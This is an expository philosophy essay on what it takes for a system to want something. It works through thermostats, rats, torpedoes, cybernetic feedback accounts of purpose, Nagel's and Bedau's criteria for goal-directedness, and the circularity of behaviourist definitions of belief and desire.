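# Defining agency, desire and will: necessary and sufficient conditions for a system to want something

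## What is being defined when we ask whether something has a desire?

A desire is a state of wanting something to be so. Philosophers use the word more widely than most people do. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, they often use it for any mental state that motivates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) mentions wanting water, craving gin, having world conquest as one's goal and wishing never to have been born, and adds that philosophers disagree about whether these are one kind of state or many.

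Desires are usually easy to recognise. In the encyclopedia's example, Nora wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup. If she can't, she will feel the urge to, find the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, keep thinking about it, and judge that tea would be good to have. Theories of desire differ largely over which of these effects, if any, are necessary for desire. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, traces to David Hume the now common practice of describing desire by what it does rather than by any particular feeling. On this view, beliefs inform an agent about how things are and how they could change, while desires attract the agent to ways things could be but are not.

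Whether someone intended a harm affects how much blame they deserve. Malle and Nelson (2003) describe legal disputes over whether a person intends every consequence she knows her action will have. Desire also bears on moral status, which is whether a being counts morally for its own sake. Richard Chappell supposes in *Theorizing about Desire* (2008) that getting what one wants is good for one. If so, anything with desires can fare well or badly.

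### A thermostat, a rat and a person at the fridge

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns a heater on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warm enough. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer. A hungry rat in a laboratory box presses a lever, a sugar pellet drops into a tray, and the rat presses again. A thirsty person walks to the kitchen and opens the fridge for a drink. If the fridge is empty, she tries the tap.

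The thermostat and the person both show goal-directed behaviour, if that means only behaviour that tends towards an outcome and adjusts to obstacles, with or without a mind behind it. The rat probably does too, though watching it press a lever that works is weak evidence that it would adjust to obstacles.

Desire is a state and not a pattern of behaviour, so it can be present when no one acts on it. The person may want a drink for an hour but stay on a phone call instead. Most people would readily say that she wants one, and would say much the same of the rat and its sugar. If they said that the thermostat "wants" the room warmer, they would mean it only figuratively. A definition should show whether these judgements reflect a real difference between the three cases.

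To intend something is to be settled on it. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, studied how English speakers tell intending from wanting. People can want anything, including someone else's action, but they intend their own actions. In a sample from a news database, what followed "intend", "plan" or "decide" referred to the agent in 98 per cent of cases, against 63 per cent for "want", "wish" and "hope". Speakers also treat desires as inputs to deliberation and intentions as its results, and they take signs of commitment as evidence of intention. When students filled in the missing verb in a sentence about a woman moving to Europe, 84 per cent chose an intention verb if she had already given notice, and 15 per cent if the move was a childhood dream for "some day". Someone can also want to hear a talk at three and want to go running at three without making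 a mistake, but she is making one if she knowingly intends to do both.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined a person's will as the desire that moves them all the way to action. Suppose someone wants a beer but also wants to keep a clear head, and resolves to have water. If she then goes to the fridge and takes the beer, her will was the desire for beer, despite her resolution.

### Conditions and counterexamples

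Philosophers usually define a term by giving a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if everything the term applies to meets it, and sufficient if the term applies to everything that meets it. A single counterexample can refute either claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses as an example the traditional definition of a Cockney as someone born within the sound of Bow Bells, the bells of a London church. If two tourists have a baby near the church and take her home to Oslo a week later, she meets the condition, but hardly anyone would call her a Cockney, so the condition is not sufficient. If a local woman gives birth early while visiting Kent, and her daughter then spends eighty years living beside the church, the daughter fails the condition, but her neighbours would still call her a Cockney, so it is not necessary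 either.

A counterexample to a definition of desire need not be real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes definitions that have no actual counterexamples from those that have no possible ones. Much of the writing on desire uses the second, stricter standard, which is why invented creatures appear in it so often.

Desire can't be defined as movement towards an outcome, because such movement is neither sufficient nor necessary for desire. A falling stone moves towards the ground but desires nothing, and a person who wants a drink may stay on the phone instead of getting one. An obvious repair is to define desire as a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions and may never show itself. This definition includes the person on the phone, but it also includes the stone, since stones have a tendency to fall. Critics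 of such definitions have raised the further case of a woman with a stutter, who has a tendency to stutter but no desire to.

### The word, the thing and the evidence

Someone who asks for a definition of desire may want to know what the word means, what desire is, or what would count as evidence that a system has one. People often confuse these questions. *Brains and Behavior* (Putnam, 1965), a paper about pain, uses the names of diseases to distinguish them. Doctors identified polio by its symptoms before anyone found the virus that causes it. After the discovery, they said that certain patients who had all the symptoms but not the virus had never had polio. If "polio" had simply meant the symptoms, a doctor who had earlier suspected that such a patient didn't have polio would have been contradicting himself. Putnam suggested that the name of a disease means something like "the disease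 normally responsible for these symptoms". Doctors had to discover that polio is an infection with a particular virus, and could not have learned this by studying the word. The symptoms were fallible evidence, since a patient could also have the disease without the usual symptoms.

Work on desire divides in the same way. Malle and Knobe studied the word and the concept behind it, and explicitly set aside the question of what desires ultimately are. Russell took up that question in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), where he remarked that we know we have desires but do not know what constitutes one. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's much-quoted line, "The primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", describes a sign of desire, and turning it into a definition takes a further argument. People's reports about themselves are also evidence of desire, but Russell thought they were weaker evidence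 than they seem. He thought we discover our own motives as we discover other people's, by observing actions and inferring the desire that could have prompted them.

An "if" sentence can give a reason why something is so or only a reason for thinking that it is, and the wording may not show which the speaker means. "If Solange was present, it was a good seminar" could be true because her contributions make seminars good, in which case her presence is a reason why the seminar was good. It could also be true because she has a knack for picking good seminars, in which case her presence is only a reason for thinking that this one was good. "If the rat keeps working for sugar, it wants sugar" is ambiguous in the same way, since it may describe what the wanting consists in or only how an observer could tell.

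Objections to a definition of the word "desire" often don't apply to a theory of what desire is. People grasp the idea of desire without hearing about reward-based learning, which would be a fair objection to a dictionary entry that mentioned it. But it is a weak objection to the theory that desire will turn out to be a mechanism of reward-based learning, since people also learn the word "water" without hearing about hydrogen, even though water contains hydrogen.

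Desire may differ from polio in that no single underlying state may cause the behavior we treat as signs of it. Some philosophers hold that having desires consists in behaving in ways that justify others in interpreting one as having them. If they are right, behavior is much more closely connected to desire than a fever is to a virus. Putnam himself warned that the analogy was partial, since a person can have polio without knowing it but cannot have a severe pain without knowing it.

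Whether someone counts as having a desire can also depend on the purpose of the definition. Chappell imagines mistaking a plastic apple for a real one and feeling tempted to eat it. In ordinary usage he desires to eat it, but he doesn't if desires are supposed to be things whose fulfilment does a person good. Either answer can explain his behaviour, because a desire for a pleasant taste, combined with a false belief about the apple, would also lead him to it. That explanation would better account for why he stops eating once he discovers his mistake.

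### Kinds of desire

Ben, another character in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, wants a new pair of skates for two or three months before he gets them. Philosophers call his desire standing when it plays no part in what he is thinking or doing, which is most of the time, and occurrent when it does. An occurrent desire need not determine what someone does, since a man making breakfast may still be thinking longingly of bed. Some philosophers accept only occurrent desires as real and regard standing ones as tendencies to produce them. But standing desires seem to explain things. Nora is delighted by a new tin on her boyfriend's kitchen counter because she wants to try new kinds of tea, and it is natural to say that she wanted this before she saw the tin. A definition that considered only present activity would also imply that Ben stops wanting the skates whenever he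 falls asleep.

The person at her desk wants to open the fridge door only as a means to getting the drink, so that desire is instrumental. A desire for something at least partly for its own sake is intrinsic. One can want the same thing both ways, as a father may want his child to do well for the child's sake and also because worry would otherwise keep him awake. A realizer desire is an intermediate case. Someone who wants to be civil may for that reason want not to shout at a drunk outside his window, and his restraint is an instance of civility rather than a means to it.

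Chappell doubts that instrumental desires are really desires. A prisoner wants a hacksaw in order to escape. If he gets the saw and it proves useless, he can hardly console himself that he got one of the things he wanted, and if he escapes without it, he won't feel that anything is missing. A reader objected that escape may itself be a means to seeing one's family, and seeing one's family a means to a good life, so very few desires would count as desires on this argument. Chappell answered that many people want time with their families for its own sake, which seems right. The dispute matters little for defining desire, because an instrumental desire is fairly easy to explain given an intrinsic desire and a belief about what would serve it, and the hard part is explaining intrinsic desires.

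Desires also have strength. On the usual account, one desire is stronger than another if, all else being equal, the agent would act on it when she believes she can satisfy only one of the two. Burdman, in *Dimensions of Desire Strength* (2025), argues that this is one of several measures, none of which has priority. How intensely a person feels a desire, how highly she values its object, how much it motivates her, how long it persists and how often it recurs can vary independently. Burdman's wish to see his daughter again is among his strongest, yet it stays in the back of his mind while he writes. Smokers report stronger cravings when they expect a chance to smoke soon, which seems to reflect the expectation more than any change in how much they want the cigarette. If Burdman is right, there may sometimes be no single answer to which of two things a rat or a person wants more.

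Finally, a desire has content, which is what it is about, and that content gives it a satisfaction condition, the state of affairs that would fulfil it. "Nora wants tea" leaves this condition vague, because she might want to possess a cup of tea or to drink one, and either soon or someday. If only drinking it soon would satisfy her, her desire is that she drink some tea soon. Some philosophers say instead that the desire is simply for tea, which matches how people talk. But there seems to be a fact about which outcome would satisfy even an owl hunting a vole. The complete condition is hard to state, since Nora might protest that she had not got what she wanted if the tea turned out to be stale or to contain arsenic.

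### What a successful definition must do

A definition of desire must cover the clear cases, such as the person at the fridge and Ben asleep. A definition that implies rats want nothing would need a very good argument.

A definition of desire must also exclude tics and falling stones. Russell observed that a stone rolling downhill "shows no pertinacity in trying to get to the bottom", since any ledge will stop it. Rivers are harder to exclude, because water keeps moving until it reaches the sea or a place it could leave only by going uphill. Russell conceded that one might say the water desires the sea, and thought nobody says so because physics accounts for its movement. But he added that if we knew more about animals, we might find physical and chemical reactions sufficient to account for them too, and stop attributing desires to them. So a definition cannot exclude the river merely because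 it has a physical explanation, and must identify something that the rat has and the river lacks.

People's judgements about the thermostat are less firm, so a definition may have some freedom there. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for a definition that keeps the central uses of a term and stipulates the rest. An explication of desire could either count the thermostat as having desires or exclude it, as long as the reason also applied to other systems.

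A definition of desire should also cover what the system desires, because knowing only that it desires something leaves out most of what people want to know. In ordinary use, the thermostat's behaviour tends as much towards a sensor at 20 degrees as towards a room at 20 degrees, but if someone cups a warm hand round the sensor, the heater goes off even though the room is cold. Similarly, the rat might be pressing for the sugar, for the sweetness or to end its hunger.

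The definition must also avoid the vocabulary it is defining. This clearly rules out "want", "prefer" and "goal". "Try" is a less obvious problem, because it is hard to explain how trying to get a drink differs from just moving towards the fridge without mentioning that the person wants the drink. Even "belief" may make the definition circular, if explaining belief requires the concept of desire. Philosophers often say that beliefs ought to fit the world, whereas the world ought to fit our desires, but it is far from obvious that anyone could explain the second "ought" without mentioning somebody who wants something.

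## Can goal-directed behaviour be defined without mentioning a mind?

A definition of desire can avoid words like "want" and "try" if it starts from behaviour that an engineer could describe. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. They also wrote a short paper about purpose with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, and Pickering traces it to that project in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The paper helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, estimates that the paper is now the most cited modern work on teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes.

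### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown ball's flight is passive because the thrower supplied the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. The paper concedes that "may be interpreted" is vague. It defines negative feedback more exactly, as control of an object's next action by its distance from the goal, so that signals from the goal hold back any output that would overshoot. It calls purposeful behaviour of this kind teleological.

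Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees is in a room at 17. The error is three degrees, so the heater comes on. Its fuel supplies the energy, so the behaviour is active. As the room warms, the error shrinks to zero and the heater goes off.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives a target-seeking torpedo as an example of a purposeful machine. Such a torpedo might have a microphone on each side and steer towards the louder sound. When the target ship turns, the angle between the torpedo's heading and the ship widens, and the rudder moves to close it. If the rudder responds too strongly, the torpedo swings past the right heading, receives an even stronger signal to turn back, swings further the other way and eventually misses. The paper describes this fault in a machine chasing a light and compares it to a disorder in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain.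 When these patients lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The paper suggests that the cerebellum mainly controls feedback in purposeful movement, a hypothesis that can be stated without mentioning what the patient wants.

A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the movement once it has begun. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two claims are consistent only if the snake's earlier sight of the frog counts as feedback, which stretches the term a good deal.

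### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised nearly every term in the 1943 proposal in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted that, under its definition, a motionless object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He also noted that the proposal leaves "correlation" undefined, and that in the ordinary sense almost any two things are correlated. A clock that breaks down just as a church bell rings has reached a final condition correlated in time with another event, even though the clock was not working towards that event. Requiring feedback excludes the clock, because no error signal was guiding it towards the bell's ringing.

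Taylor's more lasting objection was that nobody can pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A successful torpedo hits a ship's hull and soon afterwards lies in pieces on the seabed. It reliably reaches both final conditions, but we call the first one its goal, perhaps only because we know why navies build torpedoes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. In an example reproduced in *The Things We Do*, they imagined a car chasing a man down a road to run him over, and asked whether an analysis of the car's behaviour would differ in any important way if mechanical senses and controls were driving instead of a human. It makes little difference if the analysis covers only the car's behaviour, because either car will swerve when the man does. But a human driver might mean only to frighten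 the man and plan to brake at the last second, and until then the car would move exactly as it would if the driver meant to kill him.

They also criticised Taylor for offering no account of purpose himself. He then gave one in terms of belief and desire, either of which could be tacit. That account may well be correct, but it can't be used to define desire in terms of purpose, because it already relies on desire.

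### Persistence, plasticity and the marble in the bowl

Later writers tried to say more precisely what pattern of behaviour shows a goal. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* sets out two criteria used by the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Behaviour is plastic with respect to a state if the system can reach that state by alternative paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to events that threaten to prevent that state. Plasticity was also central to the British philosopher Richard Braithwaite's 1947 account, which Kodaj builds on in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) includes an example from the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff, in which a rat that has been running through a maze to food swims to it when the maze is flooded, reaching the same place with quite different muscle movements.

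Mammals keep the water concentration of their blood at about 90 per cent, and this process too is plastic and persistent. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and its muscles change how fast they release water into it, until the concentration returns to about 90 per cent.

A marble in a bowl also meets both criteria. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back if someone nudges it away. Adding feedback to the definition does not obviously help. Near the bottom of a round bowl, the force returning the marble is roughly *F* = −*kx*, where *x* is its distance from the bottom and *k* depends on the marble's weight and the curve of the bowl. An engineer could build a cart with a position sensor and a motor that pushes it towards a mark on the floor with a force of −*kx*, where *x* is now the distance from the mark.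 The cart is a textbook case of negative feedback, but the same equation describes the marble.

Nagel's remedy was to require that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent. Two variables are independent in his sense if, within certain limits, either can have any value at a given moment regardless of the other's value. The marble's position fixes the force on it, so the two are not independent. Bedau accepts that the condition excludes an idealised marble and bowl on the simplest reading, which requires at least two independent variables. But it excludes very few real ones. If the bowl floats on a pond, the waves supply a second variable, and nobody would say that the waves give the marble a goal. A pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature also meets the condition.

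Bedau then tries two stricter readings. The first would require two independent forces that restore the goal state, as with kidneys and muscles. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it meets this condition, because gravity and magnetism both restore it. The second would require the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones. That rules out the pendulums but also nearly everything with a goal, because a working system responds to a larger disturbance with a larger correction.

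Nagel eventually narrowed the requirement, so that the variables had to be independent only apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, whose spinning arms regulate the speed of a steam engine. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the link between them comes from how the machine is put together, not from the laws of nature alone. Bedau replies that if someone smashes the bowl, nothing returns the marble to the middle, so the marble's return also depended on how the system was put together. The amended requirement therefore fails to exclude even the ideal marble and bowl.

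The difference between the marble and the cart seems to be in the mechanism. In the cart, a separate wire carries information about position from the sensor to the motor, and someone could cut it and leave the sensor, the motor and the cart in working order. The bowl has no such part. A definition could require one, but Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined their method as one that ignores an object's internal structure. Dropping that restriction seems to lose little, since a definition can describe internal structure without mentioning a mind.

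### Missing mice and too many goals

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that signals from a goal must direct behaviour at some time if the goal is to be attained. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) that the goal object may not exist. A cat can crouch for an hour at a mousehole with no mouse behind it. The cat is waiting for a mouse, but it can't be receiving signals from one. Similarly, someone may go to the fridge for orange juice that her flatmate finished the night before.

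One could reply that a goal is a state of affairs, not an object. A thermostat set to 20 degrees does not need signals from a room at 20 degrees, since the room has not reached that temperature while the heater is running. It compares the present temperature with its setting. But this reply works because something inside the thermostat stands for the target temperature, and that is already a simple kind of representation.

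Another reply, based on plasticity, is that the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse because it would end with a caught mouse in a range of circumstances, even if the actual circumstances are not among them. This runs into Scheffler's second difficulty, that the same behaviour fits several goals. If someone put a bowl of cream beside the hole, the crouching would end with the cat drinking cream. So the cat would count as waiting for cream too, and for anything else that might turn up within reach.

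Experiments can rule out some candidates. If a decoy plays engine noise half a mile from the ship and the torpedo follows the decoy, its goal was the source of the noise, not the ship. But if someone plays the noise straight into the microphones, the torpedo will steer by that too. The description that fits the results of every such test is something like "equal signals at the two microphones". The same procedure would imply that the cat is hunting a pattern of activity in its own nerves. This is the wrong result for most desires. If Nora wants tea, a drug that produced the taste of tea would fool her without giving her what she wanted.

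Representation could solve both problems. If the cat's behaviour depends on an internal state that represents a mouse, the cat can be waiting for a mouse even if there isn't one, and it is waiting for a mouse rather than cream because the state represents a mouse. By 1917 the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had made a similar move, provisionally defining purpose in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* as the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation. But an expectation is a mental state, so Perry's definition still mentions a mind. Avoiding this requires explaining how a state inside a cat comes to be about mice without mentioning a mind, and biological function is one candidate for that explanation.

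### Whose goal is it?

Suppose a faulty thermostat has its dial at 20 but reliably keeps the room at 18. Its owner would say it is failing, but by the tests of persistence and plasticity it is succeeding at keeping the room at 18. Bedau objects more generally that, by these tests, a broken system would always count as aiming at whatever state it actually maintains.

Nahas thinks cybernetics was wrong to explain the purposes of organisms by comparing them with artefacts. An artefact gets its purpose from someone who makes or uses it, so the comparison leaves out the agent on whom that purpose depends. Rosenblueth and colleagues had seen part of this problem. They pointed out that a gun may serve a definite purpose although nothing in its working is directed at a goal, and they contrasted it with the torpedo, which they called intrinsically purposeful. They were right that the torpedo's steering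 doesn't depend on anyone's plans, since it would keep following a ship even after the navy that launched it had surrendered. But whether missing the ship is a failure does seem to depend on someone else.

Bedau proposes that goal-directed behaviour must be of value to something. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The marble rolls just as it would in any other bowl, but here it helps to keep the creature upright, so the organ is part of a goal-directed system. This is a good argument that mechanics alone don't determine whether behaviour is goal-directed. But people pursue many things that do them no good. A smoker who crosses town at midnight for cigarettes is clearly behaving in a goal-directed way, though it is hard to see how this benefits the smoker.

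In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde looked for the source of the goal in the system itself. They required three things of an agent, as summarised by Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026). The system must define its own identity and so distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality). It must be the source of its activity rather than merely one side of an exchange with its environment (interactional asymmetry). It must also determine its own goals or norms (normativity). A thermostat fails at least the first and third requirements, because its manufacturer decided where it ends and its owner sets the temperature. A bacterium swimming towards sugar is a much better candidate. It builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water, powers its own swimming, and may starve if it goes the wrong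 way, which is bad for the bacterium regardless of what any observer thinks.

This answers the complaint about ownership, but it is less good at identifying an agent's goals if the norms come from the system's need to keep itself going. A hunger striker deliberately refuses the food her body needs, so the account would need to explain how a living thing can acquire goals that conflict with its survival. The account is also hard to test. Ohmura and colleagues report a criticism that the three conditions describe how agency appears and are hard to state mathematically. They also report a 2025 review that found that none of the mathematical approaches it examined met all of the requirements.

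### Two recent attempts at formal conditions

Ohmura and colleagues distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and being the real initiator of one's acts. They focus on the last, and start with the problem of how a larger-scale feature of the brain could affect its neurons. Let *x* be the state of a brain's neurons and synapses, and let *X* be a larger-scale feature that *x* completely fixes, so that *X* = *b*(*x*). Suppose the next state of the neurons depends on both, *x*′ = *p*(*x*, *X*). Substituting *b*(*x*) for *X* gives *x*′ = *p*(*x*, *b*(*x*)), which depends on *x* alone, so *X* makes no difference of its own.

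To avoid this, the paper adds a list of symbols, *c*, which specifies an equation that the large-scale features ought to satisfy. For example, the list might require that applying function *X* and then *Y* give the same result as applying *Y* and then *X*. The difference between the two results is an error, and the neurons adjust to reduce it, much as a heater reduces the error in a room's temperature. A separate rule, *P*, which does not depend on *x*, changes the list and so gives the neurons a new goal. The paper identifies this rule with the "I" that starts an act.

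But a physical system has to store the list somewhere. If we include that store in the description of the physical state, we can combine *p* and *P* into a single rule, and the argument that made *X* idle seems to apply again. Whether the second level is independent then depends on which physical facts we count as part of the first. A robot whose program changes the equation its motors must satisfy would also seem to meet the conditions, and the paper describes its model as physically implementable. The paper acknowledges that it is not yet clear how "meaningful" goals arise inside the system, or how an experimenter could intervene on the symbols in a real brain, so for now nobody can check whether a rat or a person meets the conditions.

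Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, offer something easier to measure. They sort systems by how they turn an input *I* into an output *R*, leaving aside random noise:

| Class | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I | *R* = *αI* | The system scales its input and has no memory |
| II | *R* = *T*[*I*] | The system may have memory, but the transformation *T* is fixed |
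| III | *R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ], with *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ) | The system's own outputs change the transformation |

They claim that only Class III systems can be agents, but that being in Class III is not enough to make a system an agent. In simulations, they fed the same signals to a thermostat, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past inputs) and a memristor with circuitry that slowly adjusts its sensitivity. The thermostat responded instantly and in the same way each time. The plain memristor's response lagged by a constant amount, and a plot of its output against its input retraced one loop. For the adjusting memristor, the loop drifted, the lag grew and the sensitivity rose. The adjusting memristor therefore reached Class III, which confirms that a system can do so without wanting anything.

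It is harder to judge whether the condition is necessary, because the classes are less definite than the measurements. On/off thermostats are listed in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but these are two names for the same kind of device. In a Class I system, one should be able to work out the input from the output, apart from noise, but a heater that is on shows only that the room is too cold, not by how much. The simulated thermostat switches in a fixed rhythm regardless of its input, and a real thermostat that did this would not regulate anything. The line between Class II and Class III also depends on how a device is described. The adjusting memristor changes its sensitivity by a fixed rule, so if we count sensitivity as part of its memory, the whole device follows a fixed transformation and belongs in Class II.

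### From goal-directed behaviour to desire

Goal-directed behaviour can be defined without mentioning a mind, provided the definition can refer to the system's internal workings. Under a workable definition, some part of the system must register how far the system is from a particular state, and that measurement must control the system's behaviour to reduce the distance under a range of disturbances. Anyone can check whether a thermostat, a torpedo or a kidney meets these conditions. A marble in a bowl does not, because nothing in it registers its distance from the bottom separately from the force that moves it.

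A definition of goal-directed behaviour that doesn't mention a mind is not a definition of desire. An animal's kidneys and muscles keep its blood at about 90 per cent water, but neither they nor the animal need want this. Most people have no view about how much water their blood should contain. Bedau's plants raise the same problem for accounts based on value, since water can be good for a plant that has no attitudes.

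Desire can also be present without goal-directed behaviour. Someone who wishes she had never been born can do nothing to bring that outcome closer, and she could get no feedback showing progress towards it. The thirsty woman on the phone could at least go to the kitchen, but she might finish the call and still not go, because she also wants to get to bed.

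## Why do behavioural definitions of desire run in a circle?

The thirsty woman who goes to bed after her phone call never gets a drink, but she would have got one if she had been less tired. A definition of desire can refer to what a person would do as well as what she does. Logical behaviourism tried to translate all statements about the mind into statements about actual and possible behaviour. Putnam traces the idea to modern logic. Whitehead and Russell had identified the number two with the set of all two-membered sets, so that statements about numbers became statements about sets. Around 1930, a group of philosophers in Vienna hoped to translate statements about minds in the same way, but nobody ever worked out the translation in detail, as logicians had for numbers.

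According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, the philosopher Carl Hempel's translation of "Paul has a toothache" includes Paul's weeping, making certain gestures, and answering "I have a toothache" when asked what is the matter. Hempel held at the time that a statement's meaning consists in the tests that would show it to be true, so a full list of tests for toothache would give the statement's meaning. He later gave up both that view of meaning and the translations.

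In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle started from everyday speech. Calling a glass brittle means roughly that it would shatter if someone dropped it. Ryle thought that statements about what people believe or want are similar, except that these tendencies show themselves in many different ways. His gardener who expects rain leaves the watering can in the shed, keeps his coat handy and plants out more seedlings. Ryle is describing actions here, whereas Hempel's stricter programme would have needed descriptions of bare movements. The philosopher D. W. Hamlyn doubted that anyone could list those movements even for posting a letter, because people do it in so many ways.

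### Wanting a drink, step by step

Suppose we set that difficulty aside and let the definition mention ordinary actions. We might first say that a person wants a drink if and only if she would go to the fridge, given the chance. This fails if she keeps her drinks in the garage. We might then say that she would do whatever would get her a drink. But if her flatmate has hidden a bottle of lemonade behind the sofa, she won't reach behind the sofa to get it, because she doesn't know it is there. She will go to the fridge instead, even if it is empty. The obvious repair is to say that she would do whatever she *believes* would get her a drink. This fits her behaviour much better, but the definition of desire now mentions belief.

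The definition is also still false. She believes that walking to the kitchen would get her a drink, but she stays on the phone because she wants to hear the end of her sister's story. We could add that she would go provided there is nothing she wants more, but that condition uses the word we were defining.

We could try to replace this proviso with a list of exceptions: she would go unless she is on the phone, falling asleep, or fasting. The list has no obvious end, so one can call the problem a regress instead of a circle, as Schlosser notes in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*. But he thinks the circle is more fundamental, and the phone call suggests why. A call keeps her from the kitchen only if she cares about it, and she would hang up on a salesman. The only thing the exceptions have in common is that she wants something else more.

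Another option is to say that she is disposed to get a drink, without specifying when she would get one. A fragile glass is still fragile even if a sorcerer would keep it from breaking by covering it in a protective coating the moment anyone struck it. Similarly, the woman could be disposed to get a drink even in circumstances where she wouldn't get one. Schlosser replies that this avoids the counterexamples but misses what they show, that the connections between desire and belief are part of what each of them is. That seems right, because someone who didn't know that a false belief could send a thirsty person to an empty fridge would not understand what wanting a drink is.

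### Starting from belief instead

If someone could define belief by behaviour without mentioning desire, we could use that definition to remove the word "believes" from our definition of desire. Richard Braithwaite tried to do this in *Belief and Action* (1946). On his definition, someone believes a proposition if, when it is relevant, she acts in a way that will tend to fulfil her "springs of action" if the proposition is true and will not if it is false. Our thirsty woman counts as believing there is juice in the fridge because she opens it, which will tend to quench her thirst only if the juice is there. But her springs of action include her intentions, desires and wants, so this definition of belief still relies on desire.

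Chisholm made this objection in *Perceiving* (1957) and added a counterexample. Some people have gone over Niagara Falls wishing to survive and believing, correctly, that the water at the bottom is deep. What they did had no tendency to fulfil their wish. Presumably they also had false beliefs, perhaps about the strength of their barrels. To allow for this, Braithwaite would have to say that they did what they *believed* would fulfil the wish, which would put belief in the definition of belief. Later definitions still rely on desire. *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory* (1998) describes a well-established notion that believing something is being disposed to behave as if it were true, and explains such behaviour by the expected satisfaction of the agent's desires.

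Peter Geach used Ryle's example of a gardener in *Mental Acts* (1957) to argue that behaviour is a sign of a belief only given a certain desire (quoted in Place 1999, *Ryle's Behaviorism*). The gardener's preparations are a sign that he expects rain only if he wants the garden to do well, and a discontented gardener might want it ruined. When Samuel Johnson did penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter, he may have begun by standing bareheaded until a threatened shower fell. Nobody could recognise this as the behaviour of a man expecting rain without knowing that he wished to do penance.

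In his lecture "Method in Philosophical Psychology", Paul Grice found two circles in each definition. In the first, which he called very small, the definition of wanting leads back to wanting through the proviso about stronger wants, and the definition of belief leads back to belief through cases like Niagara. In the second, which is slightly larger, the definition of each concept uses the other.

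Place does not think that Geach's argument refutes Ryle. By Ohm's law, the current through a wire is its voltage divided by its resistance, *I* = *V*/*R*, so predicting the current requires both. Physicists still treat voltage and resistance as real properties of the circuit, and belief and desire could likewise be two dispositions that predict behaviour only in combination. This is a fair reply to the claim that beliefs and desires can't be dispositions, but it doesn't define either one. Physicists can define voltage without mentioning resistance, as the energy per unit of charge needed to move charge between two points, and can then define resistance as voltage divided by current. The behaviourists had no equally independent definition of either belief or desire to start from.

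### Chisholm's three marks

Chisholm offered a more general diagnosis. He took up a thesis of the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, that mental states are directed at objects which need not exist, whereas nothing merely physical is. Philosophers call this feature intentionality. Wanting and believing have it as much as intending does. Chisholm restated the thesis as one about sentences, and gave three marks by which to recognise an intentional sentence:

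- It contains a name or description, but neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing exists or that it doesn't. Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there were none, but he could not sit in a tub that didn't exist.
- It contains a clause, and both the sentence and its denial leave open whether that clause is true. James could believe that tigers live in India whether or not any do.
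- Replacing one name with another for the same thing can make it false. In 1944 most Americans knew that Eisenhower was in command. They did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command, although Eisenhower was that man.

Sentences about wanting can have all three marks. The woman may want the last of the juice when her flatmate has already finished it. "She wants the juice to be cold" can be true whether or not it is cold. And she may want the glass on the left without wanting the glass with her flatmate's contact lenses in it, even if they are the same glass.

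Chisholm's thesis was that we never need intentional sentences to describe things that are not psychological, but that to describe beliefs and desires we need either intentional sentences or terms that we use only for minds. People say that a cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12, but they could say instead that it will produce a slip marked "12" if you press the right keys. We could also avoid saying that a man takes something to be a deer by saying that his "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive", but that phrase is itself a term we need only for describing minds.

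The marks alone are not enough to identify the mental. Suppes (1969) points out in *Behaviorism* that statements of necessity also have the last mark. Nine is necessarily greater than seven, and there were nine known planets when he wrote, but it was not necessary that there be more than seven planets. This example doesn't involve anyone's beliefs or desires. So the thesis depends on whether anyone can replace intentional sentences about the mind with ordinary ones, as we did for the cash register.

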